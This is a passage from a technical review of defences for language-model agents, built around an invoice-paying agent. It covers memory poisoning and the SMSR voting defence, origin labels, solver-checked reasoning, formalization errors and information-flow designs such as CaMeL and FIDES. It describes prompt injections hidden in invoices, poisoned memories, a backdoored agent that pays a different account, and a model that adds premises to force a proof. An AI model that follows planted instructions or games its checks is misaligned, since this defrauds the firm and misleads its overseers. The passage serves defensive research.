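Whenever the agent saves a memory entry, a server uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, the session and the time. The harness later ignores any entry whose code doesn't match. Someone who breaks into the database without the key can't add a valid entry, and in Sharma's tests this cut the success rate of such insertions from 93–100% to 0%. The check doesn't stop a false note that the agent wrote after reading a malicious email, because the server computes a valid code for whatever the agent saves.

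For those notes, SMSR borrows from randomized smoothing:

1. The harness retrieves the 20 signed entries closest to the question.
2. It draws 5 of the 20 at random, and the model answers from those alone. It does this five times, with a fresh draw each time.
3. A second model, the judge, labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
4. The harness finds the most common label and returns an answer that has it.

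The harness counts labels rather than exact text because honest answers vary in wording, and a few identical malicious answers could otherwise win the count. In one run of 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 14 when the harness counted identical texts and in 2 when it counted labels.

If $t$ of the 20 entries are poisoned, a draw of five contains none of them with probability

$$p = \binom{20-t}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5}$$

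For one poisoned entry, $p$ is 0.75. The proof assumes the worst, that every draw containing poison produces a malicious answer. A malicious majority then needs at least three such draws out of five, which has probability

$$\delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} (1-p)^i\, p^{5-i}$$

With $p = 0.75$, the three terms are about 0.088, 0.015 and 0.001, which add up to 10.4%. With three poisoned entries, $p$ falls to about 0.40 and the bound rises to 68.4%. Bringing the bound back below 10% would take 57 candidates instead of 20.

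The proof has a gap because it covers only malicious majorities, while the algorithm returns the most common of three labels, which may not have a majority. Two malicious answers, two correct answers and one answer with the third label would produce a tie, and the algorithm has no stated rule for breaking it. If every such tie could favour the attacker, two poisoned draws might be enough for the attack to succeed, and the probability of at least two is 36.7%. The firm could close this gap by sending the case to a clerk whenever fewer than three answers have the same label.

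Random draws are as likely to miss a rare truth as a rare lie. If only one of the 20 entries contains the right answer, that entry also appears in three or more draws only 10.4% of the time. The method works best for facts that many entries repeat, such as an account the firm has paid for years.

### What the tests of SMSR measured

| Candidates | Poisoned entries | Proved bound | Measured attack success rate |
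|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Each measured rate comes from 450 trials. An attempt is one question put to the agent after the poison is in place. The 8.0% rate comes from a store with 20 honest memories, and the last three rows come from a store with 10. When the attacker varied the wording of the poisoned entries, the rates in the smaller store were 43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2%, all slightly above the bounds. Sharma notes that the margins of error include the bounds, but the unresolved ties could also have contributed to the excess.

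In a more realistic test, an attacker used only ordinary queries, and the agent wrote the poison into its own memory. The poison reached the candidates every time. It produced the malicious answer in 65.3% of 150 trials without the defence and in 5.3% with it.

On clean queries, the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 85%. The 80 clean trials covered four configurations, so if each had 20, the difference is one query. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one.

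A false memory stays in the store, so if each payment independently has an 8% chance of being affected, the chance that at least one of ten payments is affected is about 57%.

The evidence has other limits. One author designed the defence, the attacks and the 15 scenarios, and every scenario concerns policies at a fictional company. Repeating each scenario 30 times gives a precise average for those 15 but reveals little about others. In the smaller store, the success rate ranged from 6.7% to 56.7% between scenarios. No human checked the judge's labels. A second Claude model agreed with the judge on 97.6% of 84 answers, but two related models may make the same mistakes.

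The judge is also part of the defence, and a real firm can't give it a list of the attacker's false claims. For payments, the firm could skip the judge and have the five runs vote directly on the account number.

Sharma also tested a defence modelled on A-MemGuard, which compares the agent's answer with one the model gives without memory and uses the answer without memory if the two disagree. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time, less than half the rate for SMSR, though A-MemGuard has no certificate. The test favoured this defence because the model had no information about the fictional company, so its answers without memory disagreed with every false policy and would presumably have disagreed with many true ones too.

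### Why the text alone is not enough

According to a theorem from Sharma, no deterministic filter can certify safety if it judges a memory only by its content. This limits what a firm could achieve by filtering out memories that look false instead of using signatures. The proof assumes that, for any question, some fluent text exists that the search will rate as close to the question as the attacker wants. The attacker adds a false claim to such a text, and if the text is long enough, the addition barely changes that rating.

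The assumption is plausible for ordinary thresholds, since a memory that starts by repeating the question will usually be close to it. The claim about the addition is weaker, because nothing guarantees that one extra sentence has a small effect on an embedding. More seriously, a filter can reject text that is both fluent and relevant. A filter that rejects any text containing an account number missing from a fixed list would reject the attacker's text, as would one that rejects everything. The proof therefore works only for filters that test relevance and fluency, not for every deterministic filter, and it leaves open whether a randomised filter could do better.

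Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a more careful result that includes randomised checks. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a check accepts a value from a legitimate record and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the check has only the text to go on, then

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between legitimate and forged texts, which is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1, a check that accepts 95% of legitimate records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates legitimate records perfectly, the check accepts both kinds equally often, so it can block every forgery only by rejecting all records, which makes the memory useless.

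Hidden instructions are easier to spot than false data because genuine records rarely give orders to a model. A false notice that a supplier has changed banks can read the same as a real one. Fei and colleagues found that leading models, when summarising a session, marked injected instructions but rarely marked false data.

### Recording where a memory came from

The code that SMSR attaches to a note proves that the agent saved it, but not where the agent got the information. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a monitor outside the model that labels each entry by the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an outside source. Anything based on outside text remains untrusted, even after the agent rewrites it.

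Before a payment, a gate checks where the account number came from. If it came from an untrusted memory, the payment can go ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm the number or a user approves that particular payment. The approval specifies the payee and the amount and works only once. (Similar labels can follow data into tool calls within a single session.)

The agent wrote the false note about the packaging supplier's new bank in its own words, but the claim came from a PDF, so the note is labelled untrusted. When the next invoice arrives, the gate blocks the payment until, for example, the firm's supplier register and the bank both confirm the new account. The attacker gains nothing by getting a trusted tool to repeat the number, because the tool's output inherits the label of its input. Planting ten more documents with the same number doesn't help either, since untrusted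 documents don't count as confirmation.

Louck checked the design with a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. With three memory entries, up to two sessions and two required confirmations, none of the 3,270 reachable states broke the rule. A further check covers each type of step in isolation, and Louck argues by hand that the result extends to any number of entries and sessions. These results show less than they may seem to, because the gate's condition for allowing an action is the same as the property being proved. The program also produced a more informative result: it found an attack on gates that rely on an entry's text, or on a record of its sources that rewriting can erase.

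| Defence | Success of direct attacks | Success of attacks that disguise the origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing each entry's sources | 0% | 47% |
| Labels fixed by origin | 0% | 0% |

These are averages over eight models from six vendors, counting each run as one attempt. The gate also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. If the labels are right, the attack success rate with the gate has to be 0%, so the experiment mainly tests whether the software works and whether it interferes with ordinary tasks. In a trial with Mem0, an existing memory system that rewrites what it stores, the attack success rate fell from 50.0% to 0%, and the gate blocked no legitimate actions.

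The guarantee therefore depends on the labels and on the confirming sources being independent. When Louck let the attacker control one trusted source, the attack failed, but when the attacker controlled two, it succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring a third confirmation stopped the two-source attack. A firm could easily overestimate how independent its sources are. For example, if an employee copied the new account number from the thief's invoice into the supplier register, the register does not independently confirm the number.

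The gate must also be able to trace an account number to the memory it came from. If the model pieces a number together from fragments in its context, the monitor may be unable to trace it. False memories can still influence what the agent writes. For example, the agent could tell a clerk that the supplier has changed banks, and the clerk might approve the payment as a result.

Sharma's bound gets worse with each poisoned entry, while Louck's guarantee holds for any number of them. Labels are therefore the stronger protection for payments, but they don't protect a clerk who only asks the agent a question. SMSR offers a limited guarantee in that case.

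### A true memory that misleads

Suppose the packaging supplier has received the firm's payments in the same account for three years. The agent's memory contains 18 confirmations of those payments, each taken directly from the bank. In May the supplier discovers that a former bookkeeper still has access to the account, so it opens a new one and informs the firm. The clerk tells the agent, which saves one note about the change. In June the former bookkeeper sends an invoice for €4,200 that gives the old account.

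Every confirmation is true, because the firm did make those payments. All the codes match, and all the entries come from a trusted source. If the 20 candidates are the 18 confirmations, the clerk's note and one unrelated entry, a vote over separate answers favours the old account. ReliabilityRAG discards the note because it contradicts the larger group. In SMSR, a draw of five includes the note only a quarter of the time, and when it does, at least three of the other four entries confirm the old account. The origin gate allows the payment because the number comes from trusted memories. All the guarantees still hold, because the attacker did not poison anything.

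A signature can prove who wrote an entry and when, but not how long it remains true. The harness could use the newest entry, but then an attacker could override a correct entry just by adding a later one. Fei and colleagues propose giving the component that authorises actions a complete, ordered and authenticated list of the user's messages, so that nobody can replay an old instruction or hide a cancellation. The clerk's correction would then reach that component, but the component would still have to determine that this one message overrides 18 bank records. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines whether agent-memory systems enforce revocation.

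A simpler option for account numbers is to have the harness look them up in the supplier register at the time of payment and use memory only for matters such as how the clerk settled an earlier dispute. The June payment then goes to the right account, provided somebody updated the register in May.

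## Checking an agent's reasoning step by step

A correct supplier register doesn't guarantee a correct payment, because the agent still has to reason from the register and the invoice to a decision. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a program can check that text one step at a time. This kind of checking is a recent form of the certified reasoning pipeline, a system that uses models to turn an input into claims, applies explicit rules to those claims to reach a conclusion, and has a proof covering part of the process.

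Suppose the invoice agent writes that the packaging supplier's registered account ends in 417, that the invoice for €4,200 matches an order, that amounts up to €10,000 need no clerk, and that it should therefore pay €4,200 to the account ending in 417. Somebody who calls this reasoning "certified" could mean any of four things:

- The conclusion is stable, so an attacker who alters the inputs within a stated budget cannot change it.
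- Each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps.
- The premises are true, so the account really does belong to the supplier.
- The written reasoning is what led the model to make the payment.

Proving that an agent's reasoning is valid, that its data are accurate, or that an attacker can't change its conclusion does little to establish the other two. An agent can reason validly from a register with false entries, or reach a wrong conclusion that no attacker can change.

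### Neural networks that feed a set of rules

*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a design intended to be stable. Several neural networks ("sensors") each answer a yes-or-no question about the input and attach a probability. A reasoning component then combines the answers with knowledge about the subject. In the main version, this component is a Markov logic network, a list of weighted logical rules in which a combination of answers that breaks a rule becomes less probable but not impossible.

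One of their examples has a network that looks for cats and another that looks for animals. Suppose the rule that cats are animals makes any "cat but not animal" combination 20 times less probable. An attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign so that the cat network reports 0.9, while the animal network still reports 0.05. The pipeline's probability of a cat is then

$$\frac{0.9\,(0.05 + 0.95/20)}{0.9\,(0.05 + 0.95/20) + 0.1} \approx 0.47$$

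and it does not report one. If the attacker also pushes the animal network to 0.9, the result rises to 0.89. An invoice reader could use the same idea, with separate networks for the line items, the tax and the total, and a rule that they must add up.

The certificate has two stages. First, randomized smoothing limits how far an attacker can move each network's probability. For example, if the attacker's change is no larger than $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise, a probability of 0.9 stays between 0.61 and 0.99. The second stage finds the highest and lowest values the final probability can take while every network stays within its range. The answer is certified if both values are on the same side of 0.5.

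That second calculation is hard in general. Let $Z_1$ be the total weight of all combinations in which the conclusion is true, and $Z_0$ the total for the rest, so that the conclusion's probability is $Z_1/(Z_0+Z_1)$. Now add an adjustable weight $\beta$ in favour of the conclusion, which changes the probability to

$$\frac{e^{\beta} Z_1}{Z_0 + e^{\beta} Z_1}$$

This probability is most sensitive to $\beta$ when it equals one half, at $\beta = \ln(Z_0/Z_1)$. Anyone with a fast test for robustness could search for that point and use it to recover the original probability. Certifying the reasoning is therefore at least as hard as estimating its answer. For general Markov logic networks, estimating the answer is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a logic puzzle, and no fast method is known.

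Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a set of rules small enough for exact calculation. They then bound $Z_1$ and the total $Z_0+Z_1$ separately. The result is safe but may be looser than necessary, because the two worst cases may require different attacks. For Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees, another kind of probabilistic model, their bounds are exact.

They tested the pipeline on photographs of 18 kinds of primate, with 25 networks for the 18 kinds and 7 broader groups. The rules stated which groups contain which kinds and which groups cannot overlap. These results are for $\sigma = 0.5$:

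| Largest change to the image | Networks attacked | Certified correct with rules | Certified correct without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 82.9% | 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 73.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 26.2% | 15.8% |

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the rules. The figures without rules hardly depend on how many networks the attacker reaches, so they seem to describe a network under attack in every case, while the pipeline benefits from the networks that weren't attacked. In practice, altering a photograph or a PDF changes the input to all 25 networks. The 50% rows are closer to that situation but still too favourable to the rules.

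The experiment also shows that a provably stable answer can be wrong. With a change of 0.5 and 10% of the networks attacked, the pipeline's answers were provably stable for 94.5% of images but correct for only 82.9%, so nearly 12% of images had answers that were stable but wrong.

A second experiment used 4,810 news articles about nine companies. Three language models extracted share prices, percentage changes and whether a price had risen, and the rules required the three to agree. When the attacker could lower every model's confidence in its leading answer by 0.5, 100% of answers were certified correct with the rules and 94.7% without them. When the attacker could lower it by 0.9, 58.8% were certified correct with the rules and 38.4% without them. But this attacker changed the confidence scores directly and could not raise the score of a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't show how much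 text an attacker would have to change to lower the scores by these amounts, so for text the certificate covers only the reasoning part of the pipeline.

### Checking an argument that the model wrote

In the 2020 design, people write the rules and the networks only fill in the facts. A language model writes its own argument in ordinary prose, so a checker has to turn the prose into logic before it can prove anything. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, do this while the model is still reasoning:

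1. The model writes one step and splits it into the context it relies on, any unstated background knowledge, and a conclusion.
2. Another model translates these into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, which are programs that work out whether a set of statements can all be true together.
3. The solver receives the context, the background knowledge and the opposite of the conclusion. If they cannot all be true, the conclusion follows.
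4. If the step fails, the model receives a short error report and rewrites the argument from that point.

For the invoice agent, the solver might receive "the amount is €4,200", "amounts up to €10,000 need no clerk" and "this invoice needs a clerk". These three statements cannot all be true, so the step passes.

Contradictory premises would also pass, because anything follows from a contradiction. LogicTrack therefore checks that the premises can be true together and that each one comes from the problem. A model judges whether the added background knowledge is acceptable. Steps that the solver can't decide get partial credit, so an accepted argument may include unproved steps.

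Across eight reasoning benchmarks, LogicTrack raised the average accuracy of GPT-4o mini from 70.7% to 78.5%. The share of answers that were correct and had every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. Despite this large gain, a firm that required a complete proof would still need a person to handle more than half of such cases. The seven models tested are also well behind today's best.

The gains were uneven. On SARA, a benchmark of tax-law questions, where answering is similar to applying payment rules, the share of unverified steps fell from 32.6% to 10.8% for GPT-4o mini but rose from 55.0% to 68.4% for Gemini 2.5. Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the corrected arguments so that they could work without a solver. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B produced more correct answers than using the solver did (68.1% against 56.8%), but a lower score on a measure that also counts how many steps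 the solver can verify (39.2% against 47.2%).

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses an automated prover as a source of reward during training. In its method, PRoSFI, the model writes each step in prose, together with a short record containing an identifier, the earlier steps it depends on (at most four), the logical rule applied, and the conclusion in formal notation. The prover tries to confirm each record. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if some do not. A wrong answer in the right format receives 0.1, and anything else receives 0.

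They compared this with rewarding only the final answer and with asking the model to write complete proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is correct. All three versions started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The figures are for the hard problems in the ProverQA dataset and for a more difficult set built for the study.

| Training method | Correct answers, hard set | Reasoning judged sound, hard set | Correct answers, extra set | Reasoning judged sound, extra set |
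|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

A response was judged sound if its answer was right and a language model found no fault in its argument. When training rewarded answers alone, only about a quarter of the correct answers on the hard set were judged sound, compared with about four fifths under PRoSFI.

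The Lean proofs passed in only 13.77% of cases on the hard set and 4.35% on the extra set. Those that passed were typically a single call to a general-purpose proof routine and bore little resemblance to the model's own argument. *FaithSieve* (2026) calls this a locality mismatch, in which a strong prover proves the goal in its own way and misses a mistake in the argument it was supposed to check. The low pass rates are due more to the small models than to Lean. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) found that 87% to 99% of the Lean code written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 compiled when the models did the translation and the proof in one pass.

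PRoSFI's task was easier than LogicTrack's in one respect, because ProverQA supplies its problems in formal notation. Chen and colleagues warn that the formal records may not cover everything in the prose, so an argument can earn the full reward and still contain a bad step.

Some reasoning steps can't be translated into a form that a program can check. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check the arithmetic and the order of dependencies, and a language model to judge the rest. A firm could use the program to check an invoice's total and tax, and the model to judge whether the description matches what the firm ordered. The proof would cover only the part the program checked.

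When a judge checks reasoning step by step, accepting a bad step is usually worse than rejecting a good one. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, point out that later steps build on an accepted bad step, whereas rejecting a good step usually means only that the model has to try again. They show that a strict enough judge can turn a model that rarely finds the right next step into a reliable one by filtering its attempts. But repeated attempts also give bad steps more chances to be accepted.

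### Comparing claims with the documents

None of these checks establishes that a premise is true. The nearest available test is whether the agent's claims agree with the documents it retrieved. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, has one model split an answer into small claims, each with a weight, and another score how strongly the documents support or contradict each claim. A claim can come out as supported, contradicted, both (contested) or neither (unknown). Let $W^{+}$, $W^{-}$ and $W^{\pm}$ be the shares of the total weight that are supported, contradicted and contested. The system releases the answer only if

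$$W^{+} \ge \theta_e \quad \text{and} \quad W^{-} + W^{\pm} \le \theta_r$$

A Lean proof guarantees that the gate applied this rule correctly to the scores. Koomullil explicitly assumes that the scores are right and that the claims add up to the original answer.

The test used questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset whose questions often require facts from two documents. Koomullil altered one claim in each of 264 answers so that it contradicted the documents. With $\theta_e = 0.5$ and $\theta_r = 0.05$, the gate blocked all 264 and wrongly blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. With $\theta_e = 0.9$, the value registered for the test, it wrongly blocked 22.7%. A much simpler rule that checks only for contradictions caught 97.7% of the altered answers and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the unaltered ones, so the gate improved little on it.

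The perfect score also partly reflects how the cases were selected. Three models voted on whether each altered answer contradicted the documents, and the test included only answers that a majority judged contradictory. GPT-5 was one of the three and also did the scoring inside the gate, so contradictions it tends to miss were less likely to appear in the test.

The rule can miss a serious error in a long report, which tests on short answers would not expose. If the invoice agent's report contains 12 equally weighted claims and only the account number is wrong, the contradicted share is 8.3% and the gate blocks the report. With the same error in a report of 25 claims, the share is 4% and the report passes. To catch the error, the firm would have to give the account number much more weight or check it separately.

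The false-block rate is 6.4% when the scoring model is given all the documents at once. Scoring claims against each document separately would raise it to 35.0%, largely because a claim that combines two documents is not fully supported by either one alone. But giving the model all the documents together removes the isolation that RobustRAG relies on, so an instruction hidden in one document might influence every score. The test did not include such an attack.

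### A correct argument from a poisoned record

Suppose a thief has changed the packaging supplier's record so that its account ends in 902. Somebody at the firm has also copied the new number into the contract file. The supplier sends a genuine invoice for €4,200, and the agent reasons as follows:

1. The register gives the supplier's account as the one ending in 902.
2. The invoice matches an approved order and is below €10,000.
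3. The firm pays such invoices to the registered account.
4. The agent should therefore pay €4,200 to the account ending in 902.

The solver combines the first three statements with "the agent should not pay the account ending in 902" and finds a contradiction, so it passes the argument. LogicTrack's premise check also passes, because each premise comes from the supplied material. The grounding gate finds that two documents support the account number and none contradict it. If the contract still showed the old account, the claim would be contested and the gate could block it, so the thief has to corrupt the records consistently.

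Koomullil concedes that the method cannot detect false claims that match a corrupted document store. A stored fingerprint can show that the documents have changed since an approved snapshot, but not that the snapshot was sound. Successful checks might even make matters worse, since a clerk who sees a complete proof has less reason to phone the supplier.

Step checking helps if the attack makes the agent reason badly. Suppose the register is correct and a hidden note in the PDF tells the agent to use another account. To follow the note, the agent needs a premise that the register does not contain, and the checker can reject that premise. This works only if the firm decides which sources may supply which premises. If any sentence in the PDF counts as a premise, the checker will accept the thief's note just as it accepts the register.

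### What changes in translation

A solver checks only the formal version of an argument, which in most of these systems is written by a language model. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) notes that the model may leave out a premise or reverse an implication, and the solver then returns a correct verdict on the wrong problem. The language model that does the translation is therefore a trusted part of the system, and it is the weakest of the trusted parts.

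Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, distinguish three ways a translation can go wrong. Error induction turns a correct step into a false formula. Silent correction turns a wrong step into a true formula. Semantic drift produces a formula with the same truth value as the step but a different meaning. They took 12,784 steps from human-checked mathematical arguments, altered them to make them wrong, and had eight translators convert both versions into Lean. A prover then tried to prove or refute each translation.

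All four translators fine-tuned for the task often turned wrong steps into provable formulas, and those that handled correct steps best were the most prone to this. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less often. In one case, a step started from $3^x = 5$ and reached a wrong result, and the translator declared $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies that equation, so the premises became contradictory and the wrong result became provable.

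The benchmark can only give a lower bound on unfaithful translation, because it can miss some cases. For example, a translator that wrote $0=0$ for every correct step and $0=1$ for every wrong one would pass, although its formulas would have nothing to do with the text.

For payments, the dangerous error is a translator silently correcting the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent writes that the registered account is the one in the supplier's email, but the translator writes a formula that refers to the account listed in the register, because that is what "registered" means. The corrected argument passes the check, and the agent pays the account in the email.

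Kim and colleagues tested whether models distort a translation to make a proof work. On 303 logic problems, they found no systematic distortion when one model translated and proved in a single pass, and the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When the researchers locked the translation before asking for the proof, GPT-5 added its own premises in 107 cases over three runs. In more than half of those cases, the added premise was the conclusion itself. A program can catch added premises by comparing the premises before and after the proof step.

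DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to catch because they came earlier, in the translation. In one case, it translated "a design by Max" in a question as designs that Max adores. The proof was consistent with the mistranslation, and the language model that reviewed it did not detect the error.

Several methods reduce such errors. In VeryTrace, the model that extracts the premises isn't shown the argument, so it can't adjust them to fit. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates text into logic and back, uses a solver to test whether the results are equivalent, and repairs the translation step that failed. A misreading preserved in both directions of translation would still pass. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a scoring method that cut the number of translations that drifted from the original meaning by 47%.

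*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives possible readings of a sentence by fixed rules and certifies a formula if it matches at least one. Of these methods, it comes closest to a proof, but if the sentence is ambiguous, the formula may match a reading that the writer never intended. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) observes that people use even a plain word like "positive" both for numbers above zero and for numbers that may be zero. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) states that no program can fully check a formula against an informal request, because only the person who made the request knows what it meant.

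The firm can avoid much of the problem because its payment rules are few and rarely change. Someone can write them in formal notation once, deciding then whether an invoice for exactly €10,000 needs a clerk and whether the limit includes tax. Ordinary code can then insert the amount and account number from database fields. No model translates anything during a payment, but the proof covers only what the fields and rules express. Deciding whether a vague description on an invoice matches the order still takes judgement.

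### From the checked argument to the payment

A backdoored agent could write a flawless argument for paying the account ending in 417, then enter one ending in 902 in the transfer call. Every step would pass because the checker examined only the written argument, which did not determine the payment. Recent research suggests that written reasoning only partly shows how a model reaches its answer, and Chen and colleagues note that training on answers alone can make the reasoning less informative.

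If the harness builds the transfer from the checked conclusion and ignores any account number the model writes elsewhere, the firm doesn't have to know how the model reached its decision. The 902 that the backdoored agent wrote would then never reach the bank. Systems that require a proof before each action apply the same approach to everything an agent does.

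## Controlling which data can influence an action

Louck's labels record where each memory came from, so that a false note cannot direct a payment. Information-flow control extends this labelling to all the data an agent handles. The harness attaches a label to every piece of data, works out new labels as the agent combines data, and checks the labels before each tool call.

### Labels and how they combine

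Dorothy Denning set out the theory in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A lattice is a set of labels ordered from less to more restrictive. For any two labels, it contains a least upper bound, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents with two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result:

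$$\{A,B,C\} \sqcup \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

For the invoice agent, the supplier register is trusted and a supplier's PDF is untrusted, so a summary of both is untrusted. If the packaging supplier may read its own contract and a rival may read its own price list, neither may read a message based on both documents.

A policy determines which actions are allowed, based on the data's labels. One basic rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. This second rule limits what an injection can leak, but doesn't prevent the injection itself.

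These rules block too many actions when applied to an ordinary agent. Nobody can tell which words in the context influenced a model's output, so once the agent has read an untrusted PDF, everything it writes counts as untrusted and it can't pay an invoice. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL on one invoice

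Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL around two language models and an interpreter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model, the planner, sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program to carry out the request. The other model, which is quarantined, reads untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and enforces the policy.

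Suppose the clerk types "Pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice if it matches the order." Slightly simplified, the planner's program might be:

```
supplier = lookup_supplier("packaging supplier")
invoice  = latest_invoice(supplier)
amount   = ask_reader("What is the total?", invoice)
order    = open_order(supplier)
if amount == order.total and amount <= 10000:
    pay(supplier.account, amount)
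else:
    refer_to_clerk(invoice)
```

1. The planner writes the program before anything opens the invoice, and never sees the PDF.
2. The interpreter fetches the supplier's record, which it labels as coming from the register, and the invoice, which it labels untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the PDF and returns 4,200. The interpreter labels this number untrusted too, because it came from the PDF.
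4. The interpreter compares the number with the order. The result decides which branch runs, but both branches were in the program from the start.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the firm's policy, which requires the account to come from the register but lets the amount come from an invoice. The payment goes ahead.

Suppose the PDF contains a hidden instruction to pay an account ending in 902. Only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't call the payment tool. The model can return a false total, but then the total won't match the order and the invoice will go to the clerk. If the planner took the account number from the PDF by mistake, the policy would block the payment.

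The main property, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but can't add a branch.

### How FIDES differs

Planning everything in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what a document contains. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, instead lets the model choose one tool call at a time. Whenever a tool returns data less trusted than the model's current context, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in later calls, and the harness fills in the contents. On a bank statement, for example, the model might see the dates and amounts but only a variable name in place of the reference the payer wrote.

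The model can open a variable to read its contents, but this makes the model's context untrusted, and the policy then blocks later payments. The model can instead ask a quarantined model about the contents and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries only one bit, too little for a hidden instruction, so a policy may let it influence an action. For example, the invoice agent could ask whether a PDF mentions a dispute and refer the invoice to a clerk if it does, although an attacker could still cause the wrong answer.

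Microsoft (2026) released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* also describes an experimental version for the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI that labels material from public code repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. Whoever assigns the labels is therefore a trusted part of the system.

### The cost in completed tasks

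*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's results on the AgentDojo benchmark. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says, a little more cautiously, that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

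Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with an older model, GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Under attack, the undefended agent carried out 152 injections and FIDES carried out none. FIDES completed far fewer banking tasks than the undefended agent, partly because many of them require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

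The 7-point loss for CaMeL and the 34-point loss for FIDES don't show which design is better, because they were measured with different models. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a task completion rate 8 points higher than an ordinary agent under the same policy. With o1, a stronger model, the difference was 16 points. Current models would probably lose fewer tasks with either design.

The count of zero successful injections also depends on how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A firm has no list of future attacks, so it would have to distrust every field that an outsider can write to, which might block more tasks. The result also depends on the policy checks. Without them, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES.

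### What the designs guarantee

If the planner is honest and the labels, policy and interpreter are correct, untrusted text cannot add an action to CaMeL's plan or supply an argument that the policy reserves for trusted data. In FIDES, untrusted text can influence the choice of action only through the short answers the policy permits.

Neither design guarantees that permitted data is true. Suppose the firm has a standing order for packaging with no fixed total, so the plan has nothing to compare the invoice with. The supplier delivers goods worth €4,200 and bills €9,400. The policy lets amounts come from invoices, so the agent pays €9,400 to the registered account. This benefits a dishonest supplier but not an outsider. The firm could prevent it by requiring the amount to match its own record of the goods received.

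For secrets, FIDES enforces a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the firm's data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their secrets, and let $g$ be the combined effect of one particular series of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

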